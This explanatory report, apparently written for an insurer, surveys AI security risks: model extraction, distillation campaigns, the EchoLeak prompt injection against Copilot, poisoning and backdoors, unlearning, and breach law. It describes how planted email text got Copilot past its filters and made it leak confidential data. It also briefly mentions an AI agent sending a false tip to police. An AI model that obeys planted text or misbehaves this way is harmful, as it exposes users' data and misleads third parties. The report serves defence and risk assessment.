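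Testing whether a record was in the training data is probably harder for larger models. *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) explains that larger models train on more data with fewer passes, which leaves less trace of any single record. If all the training records are older than the records used for comparison, a test that appears to succeed may only be detecting the difference in age.

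Researchers have therefore turned to testing whole datasets. Suppose training on a record improves the model's score on it by a tenth of the normal variation between records. That change is too small to detect in a single record. Averaging over 10,000 independent records reduces the random variation by a factor of 100, so the change is ten times as large as the remaining variation. Such a test could help a publisher show that a developer used its archive, but it would not help someone whose claim concerns a single document, such as a letter.

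A test that performs poorly on average can still expose some individuals. With an AUC of 0.65, for example, it may fail on thousands of ordinary claims but identify a few very unusual ones with confidence.

### Copying part of a model exactly

*From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of attacks on hosted models, separates exact extraction, which recovers a model's parameters, from functional imitation, which trains another model to behave similarly. The best-known example of exact extraction is *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), in which researchers recovered the last layer of commercial models through their public interface.

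This layer turns the model's internal result into a score for every token it could write next:

scores = W × h

Here h is a list of perhaps 2,000 numbers, and W is a table with one row for each of perhaps 100,000 tokens. Because the 2,000 numbers in h determine all 100,000 scores, the score lists from different prompts can vary in only 2,000 independent directions. An attacker who collects slightly more than 2,000 score lists can count these directions to learn the length of h. The attacker can then use standard algebra to recover W, except for an unknown change of coordinates.

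The attack cost less than $20 for some of OpenAI's models, and the researchers estimated that it would cost under $2,000 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The attack requires an interface that returns full probabilities or lets customers raise and lower the scores of chosen tokens. Providers can restrict both features. OpenAI approved the experiment in advance, and the researchers deleted the data afterwards.

The last layer is a small part of a model. In a model with 8 billion parameters, 128,000 tokens and 4,096 numbers in h, it contains

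128,000 × 4,096 ≈ 524 million parameters, or about 6.6%

An attacker cannot run a model with only this part. The result matters mainly because it shows that ordinary answers can reveal a model's real parameters. The researchers also worried that someone might extend the method.

An assistant's standing instructions are much easier to copy. According to *From Models to Services*, simple text queries reliably extract them, even from commercial systems. Telling the model to keep them secret is a weak defence, because a user's prompts can override that instruction like any other. The insurer should not put passwords or confidential rules in the instructions. An outsider who obtained them could also use them in a cache-timing attack.

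### Copying abilities through distillation

Functional imitation is a larger commercial threat. The usual method is distillation, which means training a student model on the answers of a stronger teacher model. The student learns to predict the teacher's words as it would those of any other text. Developers routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions. A competitor can also distil a provider's model without seeing its weights, although most leading providers forbid this.

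The teacher's reasoning is especially valuable. A final answer to a programming problem gives the student one correct result, but the steps that led to it also teach the student how to approach other problems. Providers therefore often hide or summarise a model's reasoning.

In February, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of copying its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). In September, it described further campaigns by seven companies in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026).

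| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | None | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | None | Over 3.4 million in 17 days |
| Xiaomi | None | Over 400,000 in 20 days |
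| SenseTime | None | No count; bought transcripts from data vendors |

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China. It says the companies reached the model through resellers that opened accounts with false identities and stolen payment cards or keys. Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or about 860 a day per account. Some legitimate programs make that many requests, so a provider has to look for similar prompts and coordinated timing across accounts.

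Some campaigns tried to extract Claude's hidden reasoning. Claude returned a coded reference in place of its full reasoning, so that a later request could refer back to that reasoning. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek saved these references and got Claude to turn them back into text in a new session.

These campaigns also exposed the companies' customers. Anthropic reports that over ten days Moonshot secretly forwarded to Claude almost 300,000 requests meant for its Kimi model and showed customers Claude's answers. One engineer at a Chinese state-owned company revealed internal code and working passwords this way. If an insurer's provider did the same, the insurer would be using a model it had not approved and could send a claimant's medical report to a company it had never heard of.

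Anthropic says it linked the campaigns to the companies with high confidence, using internet addresses, account details and, in February, information from other companies. It has not published enough of this evidence for outsiders to check the claim.

In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI support the accusations. They call distillation the core of the Chinese companies' development strategy and also accuse StepFun. But some details are doubtful. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, although R1 came out in early 2025, before either of those models. DeepSeek might have used them for later versions, but the agencies do not say so.

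Anthropic now uses programs that look for signs of distillation, bans groups of linked accounts and asks some customers to prove their identity. It also has Claude summarise its reasoning. The NSA, CISA and the FBI go further and recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers. This could make the copied data less useful, but wrongly suspected customers would also receive altered answers, and a refusal would be much safer for an insurer deciding on claims.

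### The dispute over theft

The accused companies have said little in public. Liu (2026), in *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?*, reported in February that DeepSeek had not commented on a similar accusation from OpenAI. In June, Anthropic told two US senators that Alibaba had generated more than 28.8 million exchanges in about six weeks. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, reported that Alibaba did not respond to a request for comment from China's *Global Times*. They quoted Tian Feng, who called distillation a widely adopted technique and the accusations an attempt to hold China back. Tian used to head a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic accused three months later.

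China's commerce ministry has answered more directly, saying that the accusations against Chinese companies lack evidence and that many American companies have distilled Chinese models, according to a statement translated in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. It also argues that Chinese models appear too soon after American ones for distillation to explain their quality. Anthropic's report that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release weakens that argument. After the US agencies published their accusations in September, China rejected those too and threatened to retaliate against any measures based on them, according to MLex's *China rebuffs US AI-distillation allegations, vows countermeasures* (2026).

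American companies disagree among themselves too. In a letter published in July and co-signed by Meta, Microsoft and others, the chip maker Nvidia urged policymakers not to confuse legitimate distillation with unauthorised copying (Caixin Global, 2026). A Chinese intellectual property specialist told Caixin that neither American nor Chinese law clearly defines distillation, which may be why American developers have turned to politicians instead of the courts.

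Critics also accuse the American developers of hypocrisy, since they trained their own models on other people's work. Fortune (2026) reported Anthropic's complaint alongside the $1.5 billion it agreed to pay authors in a copyright settlement. Publishers of song lyrics are also suing Anthropic, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*. Anthropic contests those claims, arguing fair use. These disputes weaken the argument that learning from someone else's output is theft in itself, but they don't make Anthropic's account of the campaigns less accurate.

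The clearest wrongdoing is how the companies allegedly got access. Paying with a stolen card is theft from the cardholder, whatever the buyer does with the model's answers. A company that pays under its own name and then trains a competing model on the answers has broken its contract, but whether it has stolen anything is an open legal question.

### Planted text that sends data out

An assistant can also leak documents that were never in its training data. It may have legitimate access to a user's files and then follow planted instructions to send them elsewhere.

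In 2025, researchers at Aim Security demonstrated this on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read its user's emails and documents. They called the attack EchoLeak. The attacker sends the user an email containing planted text. When the user later asks Copilot about a related subject, its search program retrieves the email together with confidential documents. Copilot follows the planted text and puts some of the confidential material into the web address of an image. To display the image, the user's software requests that address, which sends the material to the attacker. The user does not have to click on anything, or even open the email.

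Copilot had permission to read everything it leaked, so checking its access rights would have shown nothing wrong. Microsoft had filters against planted instructions and outside links, but the researchers got past both. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers did not have to install anything, and said it knew of no customers harmed by such an attack.

Closing one route does not make the model better at recognising planted text, so data could still leak through another. The insurer can stop its assistant from loading outside images or sending messages by itself, and can let it read only the file for the current claim. A letter with planted text might still spoil the answer, but it could not make the assistant reveal other claimants' records.

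### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy limits how much any single record can influence a trained model. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one record, and let M be a training procedure that includes some randomness. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

P(M(D) in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) in S) + δ

A small ε means the finished weights would have been almost as likely without the record. The term δ allows a small exception, and developers set it close to zero. To meet the definition, the training software limits how far each record can move the weights in one step, then adds random noise to the combined update.

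With δ = 0, the guarantee limits what membership inference can achieve. Seeing the model can multiply the odds that a record was used by at most e^ε. If an attacker starts with even odds, their certainty cannot exceed

e^ε ÷ (1 + e^ε)

If a model is trained with ε-differential privacy, an attacker who starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that a particular record was used in training can become at most about 73% confident when ε = 1, and 88% when ε = 2. An attacker who starts at 1% cannot get above 2.7% when ε = 1. These limits hold for every possible test, including ones nobody has invented yet, even if the attacker has stolen the model's weights.

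Differentially private training lowers a model's accuracy. In 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a model with 1 billion parameters that it trained from scratch with ε of at most 2 and a very small δ. When Google gave it 50 tokens from its training data, it found no sign that the model had memorised the next 50. But VaultGemma answered only about 11% of questions correctly on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, compared with about 40% for the similarly sized Gemma 3. On BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a supplied passage, the gap was only about one point. The two models' training differed in other ways too, but a method that limits memorisation would plausibly harm factual recall most. Google judged that privately trained models were about as useful as ordinary ones from five years earlier.

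Privacy can reduce accuracy less when it is applied only during fine-tuning, because the model has already learned most of what it needs from public text. *Differentially Private Fine-tuning of Language Models* (Yu, Naik and colleagues, 2021) reported 87.8% accuracy on a test of whether one sentence follows from another, compared with 90.2% without privacy. However, this result used ε = 6.7, which allows an attacker to be up to 99.9% certain that a given example was in the training data. That is a weak formal guarantee, although real attacks may be far less successful than it allows.

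The insurer also has to decide what counts as one record. If each letter is a record and a claimant has sent five, the effective ε for that person is five times as large. At ε = 1 per letter, an attacker could in principle be 99.3% certain that the claimant's letters were used. VaultGemma protects sequences of 1,024 tokens, so a fact that appears in many sequences is less protected.

Differential privacy does not protect material that a model reads after training. Copilot could have leaked the same documents in EchoLeak even if Microsoft had trained its model with differential privacy. The technique also does not prevent distillation, because a student model can learn a teacher's general abilities without learning anything about individual training records.

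## What each kind of harm does to the system and to customers' trust

Suppose the insurer suffers each kind of harm once, in three unrelated attacks. An intruder with a handler's stolen password adds 50 invented claims, all naming the same repair garage and ending in full payment, to the 20,000 used for fine-tuning. Another intruder replaces the approved weights file with an altered copy. A stranger finds a storage bucket that an engineer left open and copies the claimants' letters in it.

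| | Manipulated data | Tampered model | Leaked material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the assistant still work? | Yes, except on claims that name the garage | Usually, unless the change was crude | Yes, exactly as before |
| How does the insurer find out? | Someone notices odd payments or finds the invented claims | The file fails its fingerprint check, or someone notices odd answers | Often from an outsider; sometimes from access logs |
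| Can it undo the harm? | Mostly, by retraining without the invented claims and rechecking past answers | Mostly, by restoring a verified copy and rechecking past answers | No |
| Whom must it tell? | In the EU, the data protection authority if the intruder altered or opened personal data and this poses a risk | Perhaps nobody, unless the intruder also reached personal data | In the EU, the authority in most cases, and claimants if the risk to them is high |

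### Whether the assistant still works

The leak does not change the assistant's weights or documents, so the assistant drafts the same replies as before, and no test of the model could reveal that someone has copied the letters. Once an engineer has closed the storage bucket to outsiders, the insurer can go on using the assistant.

The poisoned assistant also seems to work properly, because it handles a claim normally unless the garage's name comes up. An altered weights file may produce nonsense or change one answer in a thousand, depending on the attacker's skill and purpose. In both cases, a careful attacker causes no loss of service until the insurer learns of the attack. The insurer then has to stop relying on the assistant, and its handlers must write replies themselves until they have a sound model.

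### Finding out, and finding the cause

Outsiders often discover leaks first, as security researchers did with the open storage at 302.ai. The serving software detects a swapped file the next time it compares the file with the recorded fingerprint. Without that check, the insurer can detect the swap only by noticing that the answers have changed, which is also the only way it can detect poisoned data.

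That can take a great many claims. Suppose the assistant recommends full payment in a share p of cases and an attack raises this share by d. By a common rule of thumb, an 80% chance of detecting the rise, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, requires this many claims from before the change and as many from after it:

n ≈ 16 × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²

If the share goes from 60% to 62%, n is 9,600, so an insurer with 500 claims a week would need about 19 weeks of claims after the change. A backdoor that alters one claim in 1,000 moves the share by 0.1 percentage points, which raises n to 3.84 million, or nearly 150 years of claims. A handler who already suspects the garage needs far fewer claims. If the assistant recommended full payment on all of the garage's 20 claims, the probability of that happening by chance is 0.6^20, or about 1 in 27,000.

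The Legal 500 article *When The Model Becomes The Crime Scene* (2026) describes the same problem from the investigator's side. Someone may have poisoned the data weeks or months before anyone sees strange behaviour, and the resulting change in the model's answers is hard to tell from normal drift. The investigator has to work out what the intruder altered and how far the effects have spread, rather than what the intruder took, as in an ordinary breach.

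Legal 500 also says that file-integrity checks help little when the system has produced no reliable forensic records. This is right for poisoned data and planted text but too pessimistic for a swapped file. A series of fingerprint checks can place the swap between the last match and the first mismatch, so the insurer knows which answers to distrust.

An investigator who has the right prompt may still be unable to repeat the incident. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* summarises a May 2026 NIST workshop with more than 400 participants, who pointed out that an AI system can produce different outputs under similar conditions. They also observed that the technical records may belong to the model's maker, a reseller or the cloud provider. The insurer's contract may not include a right to see them.

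The participants wanted contracts to include audit rights, notice of incidents and a commitment to provide evidence. NIST plans to revise its guidance on incident response and logging, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, but the guidance won't give the insurer access to anything its provider declines to share.

Records may also be deleted before the insurer can examine them. OpenAI's abuse-monitoring logs normally last up to 30 days, while the statistical comparison above took 19 weeks. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, the chief operating officer of the security company Mitiga mentions a false tip that an Anthropic model sent to Philadelphia police, which went undetected for 72 days. The agent misbehaved without an attacker's involvement, but an investigator would have faced the same gap in the records.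 The executive advises companies to keep their own audit logs for longer. A provider holds the step-by-step record of an agent it hosts, but the customer's logs of its own identity, cloud and data systems can show what the agent did there.

Saul (2026), who runs the AWS team that helps customers with security incidents, advises them to do much of this work in advance by tracing where their data flows and writing down how each system fails, including "where compromise hides behind 'normal' behavior". The insurer might record the usual share of full payments for each large garage while it still trusts the assistant.

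### What the insurer can undo

Closing the bucket prevents further copying but doesn't remove the copies already made. The insurer can make a leaked password useless by replacing it, but it can't do the same for a claimant's medical history. Stolen weights are similar, since the thief still has the old model even if the owner trains a better one.

The insurer may be able to restore the approved weights file in minutes if it has a verified copy, though it must also shut the intruder out. The altered model's earlier answers remain in doubt. If the model handled 500 claims a week for 30 weeks, rechecking all 15,000 for ten minutes each would take 2,500 hours. The insurer could save most of that time by running the old claims through the restored model and reviewing only those where its recommendation differs from the original. This works only if the insurer saved the prompts and the policy documents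 as they were at the time, and ordinary randomness will produce some harmless differences.

Banerjee and Aarne imagine a much worse case, set in 2028, in which a poisoned coding agent inserts subtle security flaws into American software. Its maker discovers this after nine months. By then the agent has written nearly all new code, and nobody can separate the safe code from the rest, so companies and government agencies have to rewrite years of infrastructure. The scenario is invented, but the difficulty is real. The insurer is better off because a handler can judge each claim separately, whereas programmers keep building new software on flawed code.

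Poisoned training data leaves the same doubt about past answers. Unless the insurer can restore a copy of the fine-tuned model from before the poisoning, it must remove the 50 invented claims and fine-tune the base model again. Fine-tuning on 20,000 claims is affordable, but finding all 50 invented ones is harder. The maker of a large base model might have to repeat a very expensive training run, which is one reason researchers have looked for ways to remove learned material without retraining.

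### Removing learned material without retraining

Machine unlearning adjusts a finished model so that it behaves as though it had never trained on certain records, called the forget set, while keeping its other abilities. The ideal result is the model that retraining without those records would have produced. The simplest method, gradient ascent, reverses the usual training step on the forget set:

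new weight = old weight + step size × slope of the loss

The change of sign makes the model worse at predicting those records. The model also uses the same weights for other tasks, so too many of these steps ruin its overall performance. Newer methods limit this damage, usually by training on material the model should keep.

Unlearning results can look excellent on ordinary tests. *BLADE* (2026) reports tests of its method on a 3-billion-parameter model, using TOFU, a standard set of questions about invented authors. Another language model judged the answers after unlearning. On its forgetting score, where lower is better, gradient ascent got 1.34, an existing method called PDU got 0.62 and BLADE got 0.01. BLADE caused almost no loss of other knowledge.

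The researchers then trained the model on the forget set again, for a single pass, to see how much of the material came back. Performance fell for both BLADE and PDU. Such experiments, called relearning attacks, suggest that unlearning often hides material without erasing it. *PrivUn* (2026) cites work in which attackers recovered "forgotten" knowledge with only a few of the original records, sometimes by placing them in the prompt. *PrivUn* describes this as a severe threat to private information because an attacker needs very little data and only publicly available tools. Standard tests would miss the problem because they check only the model's answers, without an attacker trying to recover the material.

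*Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) argues that some of these tests add substantial new information to the model. If an examiner trains a model on the letters it was supposed to forget and it can then reproduce them, the test itself may have taught them again. The paper also reports that results varied greatly from task to task, so tests may understate the success of unlearning as well as overstate it.

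An example in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) supports the objection. Gradient ascent had damaged Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, so badly that its general accuracy was 26%, about what guessing would give on four-option questions. After the relearning attack, its accuracy on the removed subject rose by 17 percentage points, but its general accuracy more than doubled, to 55%. The extra training had partly repaired a broken model, so the gain was not evidence of hidden knowledge. However, TRIAGE also found that on three of the four models tested, the methods that looked best before the attack allowed the most recovery after it, which is harder to explain away.

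Fine-tuning on other material avoids most of the problem that Feng and colleagues raise, because the examiner does not supply the missing records. *SoK: Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) reviews studies in which supposedly forgotten knowledge returned after small amounts of training on related but harmless data. This should worry the insurer more than an attacker who already has the letters does, because a routine update could accidentally restore a claimant's letter that an engineer had made the model unlearn.

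Recent methods reduce this danger. *Not All Change Is Damage* (2026) adds a second stage after unlearning. In small Llama models, this stage lowered recovery whether the researchers trained them again on the removed material or on harmless data, but the models lost a little of their other knowledge. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026), models that used the new method recovered less after the attack than models that didn't, although both had forgotten equally well beforehand. Relearning was also slower with the method in *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) than with gradient ascent and two other older methods, but the new method still fell short of retraining.

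None of this helps much with the invented claims, even if the insurer finds all 50. *Position* (2026) cites experiments by Pawelczyk and colleagues (2025) in which every example to be unlearned was poisoned. Existing unlearning methods often failed to remove the behaviour that the poison had caused. A model can become unable to repeat a poisoned example but still favour the garage.

Material can also survive outside the weights. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a survey that covers retrieval, memory and agents as well as models, concludes that tests of the model alone cannot establish that material is gone from external stores or will stay gone after later updates. For example, a claimant's letter may still be in the search index after unlearning has removed it from the model. Because the insurer's model is cheap to fine-tune, retraining it and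 then deleting the stored copies is safer than unlearning, which is at best a stopgap.

### Whom the insurer must tell

Under the GDPR, the European data protection law, a personal data breach includes the accidental or unlawful alteration of personal data as well as its loss or disclosure, according to *Personal data breaches* from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB). The board's guidelines, in a copy posted on Issuu, call an alteration an integrity breach and a disclosure a confidentiality breach, and one incident can be both.

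The copied letters are a confidentiality breach. The insurer has 72 hours to notify the authority, unless the breach is unlikely to pose a risk to anyone, according to Mondaq's *Europe's Digital Omnibus*. The insurer must tell the claimants only if the risk is higher, as it probably would be with letters full of medical details.

Manipulating data can be a breach even if no data is leaked. An intruder who rewrites a real claimant's record in the training bucket has altered personal data. It is less clear whether adding the 50 invented claims is a breach, because they may describe people who do not exist. But if the intruder could also open the 20,000 real claims in the bucket, the insurer has to treat the case as possible unauthorised access.

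A swapped model fits the definition least well. If the intruder changed only the weights file, and the file reveals nothing about identifiable people, no personal data has changed. A wrong decision entered in a claimant's file could arguably be an unlawful alteration, but the definition leaves this unclear. The insurer still owes a wrongly refused claimant what is due under the policy, whatever breach law requires.

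These rules may soon become looser. According to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026), the Council of the EU agreed a negotiating position on October 21, 2026, under which organisations would notify the authority only of breaches likely to cause a high risk, and would have 96 hours to do so. This is not yet law. Mondaq's *EU Proposes Sweeping Reforms To The GDPR, Cookie Rules, Data Act* lists other European laws under which companies report incidents, including DORA, which covers the digital resilience of financial companies, so an insurer has to check more than the GDPR.

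American breach laws generally apply when someone acquires specified kinds of personal information without authorisation. Legal 500 points out that poisoning a model or extracting its weights may not meet that condition, however much harm it does. An insurer with customers in Europe and the United States might have to report altered claims only in Europe. The leaked letters could require notices in both.

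As quoted in the European Commission's *Article 15*, the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have measures in place, where appropriate, against data poisoning, model poisoning, misleading inputs and attacks on confidentiality. The act uses "model poisoning" narrowly, to mean the manipulation of pre-trained components used in training. Swapping a finished model in storage fits better under another sentence of the article, which covers resilience against outsiders who try to alter a system's outputs or performance.

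Article 15 applies only to high-risk systems, so the insurer would first have to establish whether its assistant is one. According to the National Law Review, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2, 2027. For high-risk AI built into products, the date is August 2, 2028, according to Leaseurope, a trade association. The act has separate rules on reporting serious incidents, but according to Legal 500, they suit safety failures better than security breaches.

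Two American state laws name model weights directly. One, California's SB 53, counts unauthorised access to, modification of or exfiltration of a frontier model's weights as a "critical safety incident" only if it "results in death or bodily injury" (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, in AGORA's database of AI laws). A frontier model is one that took more than 10^26 operations to train. Its developer must report such an incident to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.

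New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, uses the same definition (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026). It shortens the ordinary deadline to 72 hours (New York State Senate, 2026; *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). An earlier version published by the New York State Senate was stricter about theft, because it covered stolen weights whenever the incident gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if no one had been hurt.

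Under current law, stealing a copy of a frontier model's weights does not meet this part of either definition unless someone dies or is injured as a result. Both definitions also include harm from a "catastrophic risk", but the threshold is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Both laws require large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised changes and transfers, but neither gives the insurer a right to be told if someone alters its base model. Incident reports go to a state office and are exempt from public records laws, and the public gets only anonymised summaries.

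On October 16, 2026, the US agencies NIST, the NSA and CISA also released voluntary guidance for incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. They define an "SI control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that break its operator's controls. SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI. According to the National Law Review, the agencies count actions caused by a prompt injection or a deliberately planted backdoor as instructed, because an adversary directed them. A backdoored model's actions are therefore not the primary cause of a control incident, although the attack can still be an ordinary cybersecurity incident.

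Mitiga's executive calls this a blind spot. It makes sense as a way of assigning causes, but an insurer whose assistant has just sent money to the wrong garage will not yet know whether the model failed by itself or because someone planted a backdoor. Much of the practical advice is the same in both cases. The agencies recommend preserving the weights and logs as evidence, then rebuilding from verified copies of the weights, program code and tool settings.

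### Evidence on customers' trust

Security companies often warn that such attacks drive customers away. In Tenable's announcement, its vice-president Liat Hayun lists "degradation of customer trust" among the possible long-term consequences of manipulated data or models. The announcement contains no survey, experiment or count of lost contracts to support this. Its figures describe how companies configure their systems, such as the 14% of organisations using Bedrock that had not explicitly blocked public access to at least one training bucket. These figures help in judging how exposed companies are, but they do not measure how customers respond after an attack.

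Banerjee and Aarne similarly assume that outages damage customer relationships and that companies have reputational reasons to prevent integrity failures. Both claims are plausible, but neither is supported by measurements.

Hosting companies have lost business in at least one documented case, when OpenRouter dropped three of them after Dragos caught intruders stealing prompts. This is weak evidence of what a policyholder would do, because OpenRouter is a commercial partner that can choose other hosts. The case also involved only leakage.

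Customers can also react only to incidents they know about. Notification rules make them more likely to hear about leaked letters than about a swapped model, so if a survey found more anger over leaks, the difference might be partly due to disclosure. A fairer experiment would tell similar groups of policyholders about different kinds of incident, each affecting the same number of people, and then compare how many in each group renew their policies.

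## How these risks differ from ordinary cloud security

Many of the measures that protect the insurer's assistant, including strict access rights, logs, backups and timely updates, would protect any cloud software. Vassilev and colleagues argue that AI systems also face attacks that traditional software does not, because AI systems are statistical and depend on data. The argument that AI risks really are different has four premises.

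1. An integrity check confirms that a file matches the approved one, but the approved model may itself be poisoned.
2. Access control keeps outsiders away from secrets, but permitted queries can disclose them.
3. Programmers can locate and patch a software flaw, but a learned behaviour has no single line to correct.
4. Contracts divide responsibility by layer, but a model's behaviour depends on all the layers.

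The four claims are largely true, and together they imply that an insurer could meet every requirement of ordinary cloud security and still run a harmful assistant. But older software had versions of the same problems, so the claims distinguish AI risks from ordinary ones only where the older remedies fail.

### Approved software that is already compromised

In a 1984 lecture, Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, described a compromised compiler. A compiler turns the source code that programmers write into instructions for a machine. Thompson's version added a secret way in whenever it compiled the Unix login program. It also inserted the code that did this whenever it compiled a new version of itself, so the source code of both programs could be clean. In a simpler attack in 2020, intruders added malicious code while the software company SolarWinds was building its updates,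 and the company signed the updates and sent them to customers.

A valid signature on a bad product is an old problem, but the remedy used for ordinary software works poorly for models. Several engineers can independently compile the same source code and compare the results byte by byte, and a specialist can read any instruction that should not be there. A model's closest equivalent to source code is its training data, but repeating a large training run is very expensive and usually gives slightly different weights because of rounding and random ordering. Reading the data may not help either, since the examples in *Phantom Transfer* looked harmless and still passed on a hidden preference.

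### Secrets in permitted answers

Statisticians knew long before language models that permitted queries can disclose secrets. Suppose the insurer lets researchers ask its claims database for totals but never for one person's record. A researcher asks for the total paid to all 120 claimants in a town and gets $600,000. The total for the 119 claimants under the age of 90 is $588,000. The one older claimant therefore received

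$600,000 − $588,000 = $12,000

Differential privacy was developed for databases that publish totals drawn from individual records, and model developers adopted it. Models are harder to protect because nobody can list everything a model has memorised, whereas a database's owner knows which records it holds and can work out which combinations of totals would reveal one of them.

Planted text differs more clearly from its older counterpart, SQL injection, which *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) names among the well-understood flaws of web applications. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a form, and badly written software passes them to the database as part of its own command. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the user's text separately, so the database never treats the text as a command. This fix is not available for a language model because it has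 no such separation between instructions and documents.

### Repairing a learned behaviour

Many of the best-known weaknesses in AI systems have no known fix, according to *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025). One example it gives is pictures altered to make an image classifier misread them, a problem researchers have studied for more than a decade with little progress. By contrast, programmers can often repair an ordinary software flaw with a small code change.

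The same paper acknowledges that ordinary security also has long-lived flaws that nobody can patch. Rowhammer is one example. Conversely, some harmful changes to models are confined to specific parts of the model. An operator who finds the ten neurons altered by an attack like Lazarus can restore their original weights. The premise holds best for behaviour that a model acquired in training, because that behaviour is usually spread across many weights.

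Proving that a repair worked is also harder. If a model passes n independent tests without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about

3 ÷ n

with 95% confidence. After 3,000 clean tests, the retrained assistant might still mishandle one claim in 1,000. At 500 claims a week, that would be 26 a year. Even this limit applies only to claims like the ones in the test. Testing ordinary software has the same weakness, but programmers can also read the corrected code and sometimes prove that the flaw is gone.

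*From Firewalls to Frontiers* recommends that organisations plan for flaws they cannot patch and write down other ways to limit the damage. For instance, the insurer could decide in advance that, until it has a new model, no payment to a suspicious garage will go out without a handler's approval.

### Faults between the layers

*Securing the AI Agent* argues that the parts of an AI system have different kinds of weaknesses. A model server that anyone can use without a password is an infrastructure failure. A tool description that contains hidden instructions manipulates the model through the meaning of its text. A model that answers requests its developer wanted it to refuse has a training failure. These weaknesses also need different kinds of proof. One successful connection shows that the server is open, but to show the training failure, a tester has to send the model many requests and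 judge which answers are harmful.

When an ordinary cloud website is slow, engineers often struggle to tell whether the network, database or program is at fault, but they can usually narrow it down by testing each part alone. This works less well for AI, because parts that pass their own tests can be harmful together. For instance, the rare string that Hu and colleagues planted was dangerous only to a model that already had the backdoor. Ordinary programs also fail in combination, so the difference is one of degree. Even so, somebody has to test the finished assistant as well as its parts, however the cloud contract divides responsibility for the layers.

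### The case that the risks are ordinary

An attacker who finds a password in a public code repository does not need a backdoor or a clever prompt. According to *Threat Modeling for AI* (2025), conventional flaws can enable attacks on a model, and flaws in the model can make a conventional breach worse. On this view, an insurer that fixes its conventional flaws has already dealt with most of the danger.

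The harms also fit familiar categories. In *Securing AI Systems*, written for Japan's AI Safety Institute, Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu (2025) link all eleven major attacks they describe to losses of confidentiality, integrity or availability, the three properties security specialists already used for other systems.

Tenable's figures support this view, because they mostly measure ordinary weaknesses. According to the Daily Guardian, the 2025 figures come from workloads (programs and the machines running them) that Tenable observed between December 2022 and November 2024. The 2026 figures cover April to October 2025, with the AI findings extending to December (Tenable, 2026).

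| Report | Finding | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Cloud AI workloads with at least one unfixed critical vulnerability | 70% |
| 2025 | Bedrock users not explicitly blocking public access to at least one training bucket | 14% |
| 2025 | Bedrock users with at least one overly permissive bucket | 5% |
| 2025 | SageMaker users with at least one notebook that allows root access | 91% |
| 2025 | Organisations with Vertex AI notebooks where at least one has an overprivileged default account | 77% |
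| 2026 | Organisations with at least one outside code package containing a critical vulnerability | 86% |
| 2026 | Organisations that have deployed a package with a known history of compromise | 13% |
| 2026 | Organisations with overprivileged roles that AWS's AI services can use | 18% |
| 2026 | Organisations running workloads with critical vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit | 82% |

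Root access gives full administrator rights, so an intruder who takes over such a notebook could change any file on it. SageMaker allows root access by default, so the 91% largely reflects how many customers left the default unchanged. Tenable's *Popular AI Tools Used in Cloud Environments are Highly Vulnerable* (2025) also reports that 30% of the AI workloads had the same flaw in curl, a common program for transferring data. That flaw is unrelated to AI, and an ordinary update would remove it.

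Published accounts show that critical vulnerabilities are more common in AI workloads than in others, but they disagree on the size of the gap. ITPro reports such vulnerabilities in 72% of workloads with AI software and 59% of those without it, a gap of 13 percentage points. The page for Tenable's *Cloud AI Risk Report 2025* (2025) gives 70% and 50%, a gap of 20 points. Tenable repeated those figures in a later report, according to KBI.Media's *Tenable Finds AI Workloads Driving New Cloud Security Challenges* (2025).

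ITPro names the large number of software libraries on these machines as a key reason for it. If each library has the same chance q of containing an unfixed critical flaw, the chance that a workload with n libraries has at least one is

1 − (1 − q)^n

A workload needs only about 74% more libraries to raise this from 50% to 70%, and about 43% more to raise it from 59% to 72%. The whole gap could therefore come from AI workloads having more software to keep up to date, but Tenable has not published the library counts needed to check.

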